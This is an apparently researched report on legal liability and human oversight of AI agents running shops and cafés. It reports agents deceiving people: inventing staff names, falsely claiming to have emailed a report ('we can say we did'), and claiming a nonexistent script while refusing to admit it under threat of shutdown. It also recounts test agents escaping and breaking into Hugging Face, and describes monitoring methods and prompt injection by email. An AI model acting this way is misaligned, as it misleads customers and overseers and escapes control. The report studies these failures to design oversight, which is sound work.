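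The critics gave no figures for the cost, which depends mostly on how quickly the human must answer. A second person hired only to wait for calls would cost Andon Market as much as a clerk, at least $5,300 a month. But if ten customers a week asked for a human and each call took six minutes, the calls would take an hour a week and cost roughly $100 a month at the same wage. Immediate transfer is expensive for a small shop unless the clerk can deal with the matter, while a call back on the same working day is cheap. A legislator who wanted to include small shops could start by requiring the call back.

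The best-known evidence on what customers want is about automated telephone systems, so it does not quite fit these shops. When the senators introduced their bill, CBS News (2025) reported that about 70% of Americans find such systems more frustrating than human support. The figure comes from a survey by Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, according to TCPAWorld. Many of those people were probably thinking of menus that made them repeat themselves, and might have preferred dealing with Luna. Gartner, a research company, asked 5,728 customers more directly about AI in December 2023. It found that 64% would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, mainly because they worried it would become harder to reach a person. The survey predates the current generation of agents, and people's answers may have changed with experience.

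Someone asking about opening hours at midnight will probably be happy with an agent, but may want a human the next day when the shop has charged them twice. A right to a human on request allows for both, and costs the business little if few customers use it. Refusing that right also has costs, which taxpayers may bear instead of the business. Taxpayers fund consumer authorities, which handle many complaints that companies' own customer services could have resolved, according to the preamble to Spain's law.

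## Who pays when an agent causes harm: California's AB 316 and the EU product liability rules

An AI agent's mistakes can injure customers as well as overcharge them. The agent at the Stockholm café kept sandwiches on a cheap cold plate instead of in a fridge. A customer who fell ill after eating one would need money for medical bills and lost wages, which a right to speak to a human would not provide. To get it, the customer would have to show that a person or company was legally responsible. The deployer and the model's developer could each blame the agent, since the deployer never told it to buy a cold plate and the developer had probably never heard of the café.

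### The excuse that AB 316 rules out

California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. Under the section, as printed in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a claim over something Luna did at Andon Market, the rule would bind both Andon Labs, which built and uses the agent, and the developers of the models it runs on.

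The section creates no new right to sue. An injured customer still needs an ordinary legal claim, which will often be negligence. According to the legislative analysis *AB 316*, negligence in California requires that the defendant owed the customer a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. For AI, the breach would be failing to use reasonable care in overseeing or deploying the system.

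Defendants also keep their other defences, and can offer evidence that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system. The Senate clarified the point in September 2025, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025).

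The forbidden argument can sound much like the permitted ones. If Luna sold food from a recalled batch, Andon Labs could not defend itself by saying that Luna had done it on its own, but it could argue that no careful company would have expected Luna to do it. The customer could answer that argument with evidence, such as Andon Labs' published reports of agents making bad purchases and losing track of their notes. The argument that Luna acted on its own, if a court had ever accepted it, would have excused the company however careless it had been.

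No court seems to have accepted the autonomous AI defence. The Senate analysts knew of no defendant who had used it successfully, and their one example of an attempt was Air Canada's dispute with Jake Moffatt. No published ruling seems to have applied the new section yet. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls it "narrow but targeted", which is more accurate than "a simple but powerful guardrail", the description that the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, gave in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The section may matter most before trial, when a company's lawyers can no longer use the defence to push for a low settlement.

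### The new Product Liability Directive

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It exempts free software supplied outside any commercial activity, and this exemption may well cover OpenClaw, the program behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh.

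The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while those launched earlier stay under rules from 1985. (The status of products launched on that day is unclear, because the preamble excludes only those launched before it.) Mona, the café's agent, started work in April 2026, so it falls under the old rules for now. But a substantial modification can make an old product count as new. In general, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create or increase a hazard. If Andon Labs changed Mona's model again in 2027, a lawyer could argue that Mona had become a new product, though Andon Labs might reply that it had always planned to change models.

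The manufacturer is the main person liable. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so Andon Labs is Mona's manufacturer even though it has never sold Mona. A shopkeeper who rents a finished agent is normally not its manufacturer, but could become one by putting the shop's name on the agent and presenting it as the shop's own. The company that made the model supplied a component, and is also liable if that component made the agent defective. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

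A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after launch when judging this. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company's own ignorance of a known weakness does not excuse it. Member states may remove this defence for some types of product.

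### Proof, and the losses left out

The customer has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. This is difficult with a language model, because even its developer may be unable to explain why it ignored one email and acted on another. The directive therefore lets a court that finds the claim plausible order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs, and to present it in a form that people can understand. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

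If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the customer only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, without explaining how the AI works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work, and the loss of data that nobody used professionally. Only humans can claim, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claim. The directive covers wages lost because of an injury, but not pure economic loss, which is money lost without any injury or damage to property. An overcharged customer therefore has no claim under the directive, and neither does a supplier who made a pointless delivery because of one of Mona's orders.

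The directive excludes purely financial losses because its test is whether a product is safe, not whether it does its job well. An agent that charges $38 for a $28 mug does its job badly, but it is not dangerous. Lawyers also often defend this limit by pointing out that one mistake can set off a long chain of financial losses, and that the businesses involved can divide the risk by contract. The directive doesn't affect contract claims, so the customer can still seek a refund under the contract. But most of the known harm done by AI-run shops has been financial, so the directive doesn't cover it.

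The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people recover some of those losses. It dealt with claims based on fault, which can cover financial loss where national law allows it. In some cases, courts could have presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

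Lawmakers have since returned to the idea. For *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal had left. She noted that recent incidents had raised the question of who is responsible when agents cause harm during testing, before a company has sold anything. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were divided. One Green member told colleagues that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in a house. Product liability law already covers exploding chargers. The gap is in cases where an agent loses someone's money or was never on the market.

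### A granola bar with undeclared peanuts

Suppose a shop's agent orders granola bars from a small bakery. The bakery has added peanuts to the recipe but not to the label. A customer with a peanut allergy reads the label, eats a bar and ends up in hospital.

In San Francisco, the customer would probably sue the shop and the bakery under California's product liability law, which can hold a retailer liable for selling a defective product even if it took care. The agent would hardly come up, because a human buyer would have trusted the same label. AB 316 makes no difference because the shop does not need to blame its agent to seek reimbursement from the bakery.

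The agent's role matters more if the bakery noticed its mistake and emailed a warning before the sale. The agent might thank the bakery and make a note but never retrieve it, leaving the bars on the shelf. The customer could then add a negligence claim, and AB 316 would stop the shop from arguing in its defense that the agent lost the warning on its own. The shop could still argue that the failure was unforeseeable, but this would have little chance of success because forgetting is one of the best-known weaknesses of long-running agents. It could also argue that the bakery was partly at fault.

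That share affects what the shop pays. In a California negligence case, a defendant who is partly at fault may have to pay all of the victim's financial losses, but only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If the hospital bill was $30,000 and the jury valued the pain and suffering at $50,000 and put 60% of the fault on the shop, the shop could owe $60,000, which is the whole bill plus $30,000 for pain and suffering. It could then try to recover part of the bill from the bakery.

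The agent might also have told the customer, when asked by telephone, that the bars contained no peanuts. In *Livingston v. Marie Callender's* (1999), a California appeal court let a restaurant customer take his case to trial after a waitress wrongly assured him that a soup contained no MSG, a flavour enhancer. A shop that uses an agent to answer such questions would probably be treated no better.

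If the agent had found the bakery through an online marketplace, the customer might sue the marketplace too. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), another Californian appeal court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery from an outside seller, because Amazon had stored it, taken the payment and shipped it. A marketplace that only listed the bakery would have a better defence.

The claim against the model's developer is the weakest. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, so the customer might have to prove that a careful developer would have built a model that handled safety warnings better. AB 316 would stop the developer from blaming the model's autonomy, but would let it argue that another company was at fault, in this case Andon Labs, whose scaffolding did not retrieve the note.

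### The same bar in Stockholm

Under the EU directive, the claim against the bakery is straightforward. Food is a product, and EU law requires sellers to declare peanuts, so the court would presume a defect. It would also presume that the undeclared peanuts caused the reaction, because an allergic reaction is typical of that defect.

If the café only resold the bars, it is a distributor. A distributor is liable under the directive only if the customer cannot identify a responsible business in the EU, asks the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier, and gets no answer within a month. Packaged bars normally carry a company's name, so the customer might never need to ask. But if the café sold the bars unwrapped from a jar, the customer would have to write and ask who made them. If Mona read that email but forgot to reply within a month, the café could become liable for a product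 it had not made. A human who checks the inbox once a week could prevent this.

The café's position also changes if a barista crumbles the bar over yoghurt, because the café is then the manufacturer of the combined food and is liable for a defective ingredient in it. The bakery is liable too, and the customer can collect the full amount from either of them.

A platform is less exposed. Online platforms can be liable for defective products sold on them, according to the European Parliament's summary of the directive. But this rule applies only to platforms where consumers buy from traders, and only if the platform makes it look as though it or a business it controls is the seller and then fails to name a responsible company when asked. It does not cover a wholesale marketplace where an agent buys stock for a café, though the marketplace could still be liable if it imported the bars itself.

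Mona could also count as a defective product if it went into service after the new rules began. It was not defective if it only relied on a false label. If it lost the bakery's warning, the customer could argue that people are entitled to expect better from software that runs a food business. Andon Labs would be liable for that defect as Mona's manufacturer. The model's developer could avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the design of the finished agent, for example in how it stored and retrieved notes.

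The outcome is less clear if Mona told the customer that the bars were free of peanuts. The directive does not treat information as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim against a newspaper whose health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Andon Labs would cite that case. The customer would answer that a newspaper prints what a person wrote, whereas Mona produced the false statement itself, and that the directive covers damage caused by running software. The customer's argument seems better, because otherwise much of what a language model does would fall outside rules that explicitly include AI. No court has decided the point, but the customer could bring a negligence claim under Swedish law regardless.

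### Contracts and insurance between the companies

The businesses can agree among themselves who finally bears the loss, but under the directive they cannot use a contract to reduce what the injured customer receives. For instance, the manufacturer of a finished agent may agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software company, but the customer can still sue either company.

Large AI developers' standard terms often cap what a business customer can recover at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a shop that paid $400 a month for its model could recover at most $4,800 from the developer, even if the model alone caused the harm behind a $60,000 claim. A small shop has little chance of negotiating better terms.

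The shop might have a better chance of recovering money from the bakery, which could promise to reimburse the shop for claims over its food and show that it has insurance. But in these shops, the agent often opens the account with the supplier. If the agent accepts terms that limit the supplier's liability, it may give up the shop's right to reimbursement without anyone at the company noticing until a customer is in hospital.

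Companies have more freedom to shift purely financial losses to customers, because the directive does not cover such losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reported in October that JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the client. The article contrasts this with the directive, which makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for injuries but not for lost money. A consumer might be able to challenge such a contract term as unfair, but a business client would find that harder.

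Insurance matters to the injured customer because a company with no money cannot pay what a court awards. A tablet in Andon Market showed about $26,000 in December, which would not cover the $60,000 claim. Andon Labs would owe the rest, but a deployer whose only business was the shop might go bankrupt. General liability insurance normally pays when a customer is injured on the premises or by something the shop sold.

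Whether insurance pays when an agent was involved depends on the policy. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Under a broad exclusion, an insurer might refuse even the simplest version of the peanut claim because an AI placed the order, although the label would have misled a human too. Some insurers sell separate cover for AI errors, but they have few claims on which to base a price, and a handful of shops that have each traded for less than a year will add little data. A deployer should ask its insurer in writing, before opening, whether the policy covers stock that an agent bought.

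### California's suit against OpenAI

The main test of whether a company should have foreseen what its agents did is California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026 over an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had left the company's test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

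California Attorney General Bonta argues in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI is responsible for the attack. He dismisses "rogue" AI as science fiction and says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

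OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said that OpenAI's steps since July included publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI had earlier said that the incident did not affect customer data. It presumably meant its own customers' data, since Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five datasets belonging to Hugging Face customers.

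Pusateri's first point may help Bonta. If every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen it. OpenAI could reply that knowing agents sometimes misbehave is different from foreseeing this attack, but in negligence cases it is usually enough that the defendant could foresee the general kind of harm, even if it happened in a surprising way. OpenAI's stronger argument is that it took as much care as its competitors. Courts consider an industry's usual practice, but they can find that a whole industry has been careless.

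The court may never rule on foreseeability in that form, because Bonta did not sue for negligence. He sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law. Much of the case may depend on whether OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards misled people. AB 316 was written mainly with injured plaintiffs in mind, and it is unclear how it would apply to a suit by the state. So far, though, OpenAI does not seem to have argued publicly that the agents alone were responsible.

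The penalties are small by OpenAI's standards. Bonta is asking OpenAI's foundation and its company for $2,500 each per violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $400,000. It might count differently, for instance by the number of people misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works, and such an order could cost far more.

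If something similar happened in Europe, Hugging Face could not claim under the EU's directive because it is a company. OpenAI would also have a defence because the models were experimental and not for sale, unless a court decided that testing them counted as putting them into service. Jahangir described this gap around testing.

For a deployer like Andon Labs, the most relevant allegation is that OpenAI missed the warning signs. A company that does not read its agents' logs may still be liable for problems it would have found in them, because negligence depends on what a careful company should have known.

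### Where scholars would put the loss

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two American law professors, argued in 2024 that the law should treat AI systems as risky agents without intentions, acting on behalf of people. This fits an old rule that a business, as its employees' principal, pays for the harm they carelessly cause at work, even if it chose and supervised them well. The best argument for extending the rule is that a shop should not escape liability by replacing its clerk with software. Because software cannot be careless in the way a clerk can, Ayres and Balkin would judge its conduct by what a reasonable person would have done. A more practical objection to extending the rule is that the shop cannot repair the model and may be unable to pay, though it does decide how much the agent may do and can buy insurance.

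Others favor strict liability, under which someone must pay for harm even if everyone took reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who writes on catastrophic risk, has proposed it for especially dangerous AI development, with compulsory insurance. Victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside a model, and developers would have a reason to look for precautions that a court would never have thought to require. The main objection is that strict liability could discourage the use of agents that are safer than people. Suppose an agent misses one allergy warning in 1,000 and a human manager misses five. If the law makes the developer pay for every miss but makes the human's employer pay only for careless ones, some shops may keep the human, and more customers will end up in hospital. This objection is strong for a shop selling granola bars, where a human's mistakes do about as much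 damage as an agent's, but weaker for the harms that concern Weil, which are larger than any clerk could cause.

Liability applies only after the harm, when the deployer may be bankrupt or impossible to find. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and others, proposes that developers should build agents that refuse to break important laws, whoever gives the order. It compares agents with human employees, who sometimes refuse criminal instructions because they can go to prison for obeying them. Software does not fear prison, so someone has to design it to refuse. Claudius and Seymour Cash show why the proposal is appealing, since they offered an illegal wage and an illegal onion contract and stopped only when employees objected. But laws are often vague, and a developer that had to decide what thousands of shops may lawfully do would forbid some legal actions and allow some illegal ones.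 The duty would also not have helped with the peanuts, because even a law-abiding agent can be deceived by a label or lose an email, and the customer would still need someone to compensate them.

The most radical proposal is to make the agent itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most advanced robots the status of "electronic persons", so that they could make good the damage they caused. The American scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing company law may already allow something similar. A person could form a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that it will do whatever a piece of software decides, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. The best argument for making the agent liable is that victims could sue a named defendant with its own money, even if the person who set up the agent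 had disappeared.

That only helps if the company has money. Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, warned that such companies would suit criminals, because nobody could punish the software and it could move its business to whichever state or country scrutinised it least. Senate analysts examining AB 316 quoted a similar warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy that those who had profited from developing AI might "ultimately avoid liability for the consequences". Supporters can answer that a legislature could require minimum capital and insurance before recognising any such company.

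Deployers can already limit their losses without the law recognizing AI agents as electronic persons. A chain of AI-run shops can put each shop in a separate company with a few thousand dollars in the bank, and an injured customer could usually collect only from that shop's company. Compulsory insurance would protect the customer whether the liable party was a company or an electronic person, much as it protects people hit by a driver who has no savings.

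## The oversight a shop needs: Andon Labs' monitoring and a plan for one store

Insurance can compensate a customer after an agent causes harm, but preventing the harm is mostly up to the deployer, which can watch the agent every day, limit what it may do and switch it off. Andon Labs' safety report of August 2025 is probably the most detailed public account of a deployer doing this. At the time, the company ran seven vending machines in the offices of AI and technology firms, with more than 500 users and about $14,000 in total sales. Andon Labs wrote that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened, and that the agents were clearly not ready to manage businesses by themselves.

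That verdict is out of date for vending machines. In June 2026 Lukas Petersson told Fortune that the machine in Anthropic's office had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that he no longer thought humans could do much better. Shops and cafés are harder, and Andon Labs' agents still lose money there. The old report is still useful because it pairs each kind of check with real mistakes.

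### How Andon Labs watched the vending machines

With only seven machines, staff could read almost every conversation between an agent and a customer on Slack. A human reader easily notices an absurd bargain. During the $1 Happy Hour, for example, a customer the report calls Ben got $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The agent had first offered Ben $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless.

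But staff usually read a chat after the agent has replied, and the agent may describe the damage wrongly. When the agent alerted Andon Labs to the Happy Hour's losses, it called Ben's $1,000 a "major cash injection", although he had paid it in store credit. Someone deciding how to rescue the business would have needed to check the bank account rather than rely on the alert.

Staff could not read all of the agents' other output, such as their reasoning, tool requests and messages to each other. Andon Labs therefore ran other language models alongside the agents to look for obvious misbehaviour and report it at once. To save money, it gave each monitoring model only a short stretch of messages. The stretches overlapped to keep related messages together. For example, if one stretch covered messages 1 to 20 and the next covered 16 to 35, the second would include both an offer in message 20 and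 its acceptance in message 21.

These monitors could flag an agent that had started to write strangely, but they often couldn't tell whether its statements were true. Petersson, presenting himself as the only customer who did not work for the host company, asked one agent who made sure that prices were fair. The agent, which ran on a small OpenAI model, said that at least two people on a pricing team reviewed every change. When he asked for their names, it gave him four, all invented. The answer would have looked polite and helpful to a monitor that saw only the conversation, but the model's reasoning showed it looking for names and choosing "generic" ones. A customer would not have seen that reasoning and might have wasted time trying to reach the invented pricing lead, Alex Martinez.

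Andon Labs also reviewed longer records from time to time by exporting the agents' history in large overlapping chunks, each as long as a reasoning model could process at once, and asking the model to look for misbehaviour. This kind of review can connect a refund promised on Monday with the lack of any payment by Friday, but it depends on what the records contain. When Petersson asked for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist, an agent gave him a link and a summary that found no fire hazards, and told him it had emailed the document. Its reasoning included the lines "But we cannot send email. But we can say we did." If the model had left such thoughts out of its reasoning, the reviewer would have had much less evidence. A person who kept the real inspection reports in a folder could have quickly found that this one did not exist.

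Andon Labs designed some of its methods to reveal the agents' goals. It messaged each agent daily, asking it to reflect on its goals and actions. It also let the agents write private notes and told them nobody else could see these, but staff and monitors read them. That trick may not work for long, since the company described it in public and later models may have learned about it in training.

Finally, a human had to complete every purchase, which is why the customers who posed as an Andon Labs employee never got MacBooks for $5. The software that connected the agents to Slack gave them only each user's display name, so the agent couldn't tell the impostors from the employee. Human review also stopped an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing language-processing algorithms, which the agent had written after a customer claiming to have a $1 million budget asked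 for new ones.

Human approval protects the shop only if the person can see what they are approving. One agent running on GPT-5 told Axel Backlund, the other founder, that it had a script that logged in to the company's Amazon account, filled the cart and stopped before placing the order. It had no such script. When Backlund asked whether it was lying and threatened to replace its model or shut it down, the agent offered to stop using the script but never admitted that it didn't exist. An approval screen should therefore take the product, quantity and price from the seller's website, not from the agent's description.

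Andon Labs also paid refunds by hand, and at one point nobody responded while customers were asking for their money. The business's AI chief executive could not pay the refunds itself, and it wrote page after page about a "nuclear" payment crisis, along with many useless notes and tasks. In its reasoning at 7:09 p.m., it mentioned more than 30 minutes without a response, a fairly short wait for a refund. The scaffolding presumably kept calling the model, and each call added more alarmed text for the next one to read. The business needed a human on duty who could send the money, so no monitor could have fixed this.

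Andon Labs had promised, in a post called *AI misbehaviour in the wild from Andon Labs safety report*, to share alarming incidents periodically. After the report, the company moved towards more automation, and by June 2026 some of its vending agents could buy from Amazon themselves. The founders told Observer in 2026 that watching Luna would help them measure how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold. When Andon Market opened, the company wrote that eventually "humans will not be able to stay in the loop", blooloop reported. Its Y Combinator profile presents part of the alternative as AI control, which covers methods meant to keep an AI system safe even if the system is trying to misbehave.

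### A plan for one store

Suppose a deployer wants to open a shop like Andon Market, with one agent and one clerk on each shift. The limits below are assumptions that the deployer should adjust, but someone has to set them before the shop opens.

The deployer should first name a human supervisor and a deputy, who agree that at least one of them will always be available during opening hours. Both need their own access to the bank account, the card payments and the checkout so they can refund a customer without asking the agent. A printed notice by the till, the receipts and the website should all give their names, the deployer's legal name and a telephone number. A customer could then check any name the agent gave them against the notice.

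The software should identify people by an account number or login, never by a display name. The supervisor should instruct the agent through a channel that customers cannot write to. The agent should treat everything it receives elsewhere, including suppliers' emails, as information rather than as instructions, whoever the sender claims to be. In 2025 researchers at Aim Labs showed that instructions hidden in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal sensitive information.

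A spending cap is simple if the bank enforces it, such as by declining any purchase above $200 or any total above $500 a day. But it would not have stopped Ben's $50,000 in store credit, because credit costs the shop nothing until someone uses it. The shop also needs an exposure cap, which limits everything it owes but has not yet delivered: store credit, prepaid orders, promised refunds and unused discount codes. If the checkout had limited exposure to $50 per customer and $1,000 in total, Ben could have received at most $50 of credit. A checkout that blocks sales below cost would have stopped the $1 Cybertruck. It would also have stopped Anthropic employees from buying gold bars below market value to resell, which the company says they tried to do.

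These caps limit what the agent can record at the checkout. It can still promise more in conversation, and a court may hold the deployer to a believable promise. The printed notice should therefore state that credit is valid only when it appears on a receipt.

Approval gates take up the supervisor's time, so they should cover decisions that are expensive, hard to reverse or important to someone outside the company.

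| Subject | The agent may do this alone | A human must approve this first |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | Reorder from a known supplier, up to $200 | Use a new supplier, accept a contract or spend more |
| Prices | Set any price above cost | Sell below cost |
| Refunds | Pay up to $50 at once | Pay more, or refuse a refund that the customer still wants |
| Messages | Write to customers and existing suppliers | Write to a public authority |
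| Staff | Swap shifts that both workers agree to swap | Hire, warn or dismiss anyone, or grant leave that closes the shop |
| Safety | Take a product off sale | Put it back on sale |

The limits on refunds are deliberately uneven. The agents' main fault in 2025 was generosity, so a deployer reading Andon Labs' report might have wanted a human to approve every refund, but that could leave customers waiting, as some did that evening. If the agent wrongly pays a $20 refund, the shop loses $20, whereas if it wrongly refuses one, the customer is left without their money and perhaps without anyone else to ask. The same reasoning applies to food, since wrongly removing a granola bar from the shelf loses the shop a few sales, while wrongly putting it back could injure someone.

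Customers need a way to reach the supervisor without going through the agent. Complaints should go to an inbox that the supervisor reads, with a copy to the agent when the agent can help. A human should respond to a safety problem or a double charge within an hour while the shop is open, and to other complaints by the end of the next working day. The clerk should be able to pause card payments and refund up to $50, because customers in the shop will ask the clerk first.

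Some checks have to look for things the agent has failed to do. Stan reported, for example, that Luna forgot the attendance policy. Ordinary software that counts late arrivals could also compare the shop's other rules with its records each night and alert the supervisor to an unpaid refund or a missing fridge temperature. Anthropic gave Claudius a tool for setting itself reminders, but this helps only if the agent remembers to use it. The supervisor should keep the master copy of the rules, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

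Logs should record what the model read, each tool call and its result, which model was running and which human approved the action. The shop should keep the logs where the agent cannot change them. Call recordings would help a customer prove the price Luna quoted, but California law generally requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to being recorded, so the agent should announce the recording at the start.

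The supervisor also needs a way to stop the agent without the agent's agreement. Andon Labs had seen no agent refuse maintenance or shutdown by August 2025, but a message asking the agent to stop may arrive too late. Seymour Cash's message to Claudius came after Claudius had already started a checkout. The stop should freeze the payment card, suspend the agent's email account and end its access to the checkout. The supervisor should test it every month without warning and check whether any orders still go through.

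The shop has to be able to keep selling after the agent is stopped, or the supervisor will hesitate to stop it. That would be difficult at Andon Market. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), an SFGate reporter was not allowed to buy a can of soda from the clerk. He had to order it by telephone from the agent, Luna, which at first misinterpreted his order as lollipops. A printed price list under the counter would let the clerk keep serving customers while the agent was off.

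A deployer may not have to build all these controls itself. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that OpenClaw, the free software that ran the agent behind the attack on Scott Shambaugh, now includes approval controls, role-based permissions and auditing. Software can hold an order until a human approves it, but the deployer still has to find someone to review the orders.

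### What the approvals would cost and catch

Suppose the agent makes 40 decisions a day and gets 1% of them seriously wrong, meaning the mistake endangers someone or costs them a sum they would care about. In a 30-day month it makes 1,200 decisions and 12 serious errors. If the gates hold 5% of decisions for approval, the supervisor handles 60 a month, or two a day. At five minutes each, they would take five hours and cost $250 at $50 an hour. Andon Market spends about $13,000 a month on rent and one clerk, so the approvals would add about 2% to that.

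Both starting figures are guesses. Luna has described making dozens of decisions a day, but the Stockholm café, where Tuutti found very few purchases on most days in November, may need fewer. At 15 decisions a day, the same percentages give four or five serious errors a month and less than two hours of approvals.

How many errors the gates catch depends on which decisions they hold. Sixty decisions picked at random would contain only 0.6 of the 12 errors on average. The gates in the table should do better because they select risky decisions. Suppose they hold six of the errors and the supervisor notices five. Seven serious errors a month would still get through, one that the supervisor missed and six that never reached a gate.

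A deployer can use the same figures to decide which decisions should need approval. A five-minute check costs $4.17 of the supervisor's time. It is worthwhile on average if the chance of an error, times the chance that the supervisor notices it, times the loss avoided, is more than $4.17. With a 1% chance of error and a supervisor who notices five errors in six, the break-even loss is $4.17 ÷ (0.01 × 5/6), or $500. If a decision is ten times as likely to be wrong, such as a first order from an unfamiliar supplier, the break-even loss falls to $50. Reviewing the price of a single mug would therefore not be worthwhile, but reviewing $700 of prints of Luna's own art would have been. A decision that could put a customer with an allergy in hospital should be checked at almost any error rate.

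Approving everything would take 100 hours a month and might still let errors through. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues reported an experiment in which volunteers searched for tools in images resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Checking purchase orders is a different task, but a supervisor who also missed 30% of errors would let through three or four of the month's 12.

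Better agents make this problem worse. If the error rate falls to 0.1% and the gates still hold half the errors, the supervisor will see one bad decision in every 100 approvals, or about one every seven weeks. It would be hard to keep reading every order carefully when so few are bad.

Reading random logs is a poor way to find errors that never reach a gate. If the supervisor read 60 of the other 1,140 decisions each month, they would find about one serious error every three months. Complaints and nightly checks point to particular decisions, and the caps limit how much the remaining errors can cost.

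### Whether the human would notice

Andon Labs calls human-in-the-loop safety a mirage, and some research supports it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them, and that requiring it can make a faulty system look legitimate. People tend to defer to an algorithm's mistakes and sometimes override its correct outputs. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and submit that evidence to public review.

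His conclusion probably applies more to dismissing workers than to buying napkins. Many of the government decisions he was concerned with, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, have no obvious right answer that a reviewer can check the algorithm's against. A supervisor can tell from the stockroom that a small café does not need 6,000 napkins. When Luna recommended dismissing a worker, the reviewers had to judge the worker's conduct over several months, and they had already told Luna what they thought of it.

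The deployer can also collect the kind of evidence Green wants. It could plant two bad orders among each month's 60 approvals and cancel them if the supervisor approves them. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans. After six months, the deployer would know how many of the 12 planted orders the supervisor had caught. That is a small sample, but a supervisor who had approved all 12 would clearly not be reading the orders. The planted orders might also help the supervisor stay alert, because bad orders would be less rare.

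The SFGate reporter complained that humans still had to "rubber stamp" Luna's decisions. But one human refused to send the email to MIT, and Andon Labs refused to hire a candidate without a reference, so the description doesn't fit those cases. It fits the newsroom's PlayStation purchase much better, if a human completed it. All these people could say no, but someone whose job is to carry out the agent's orders will probably refuse less often than someone whose job is to check them. The deployer should define the supervisor's job in the contract as checking the agent's orders, and pay for the five hours.

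Otherwise the supervisor may mainly be there to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes.

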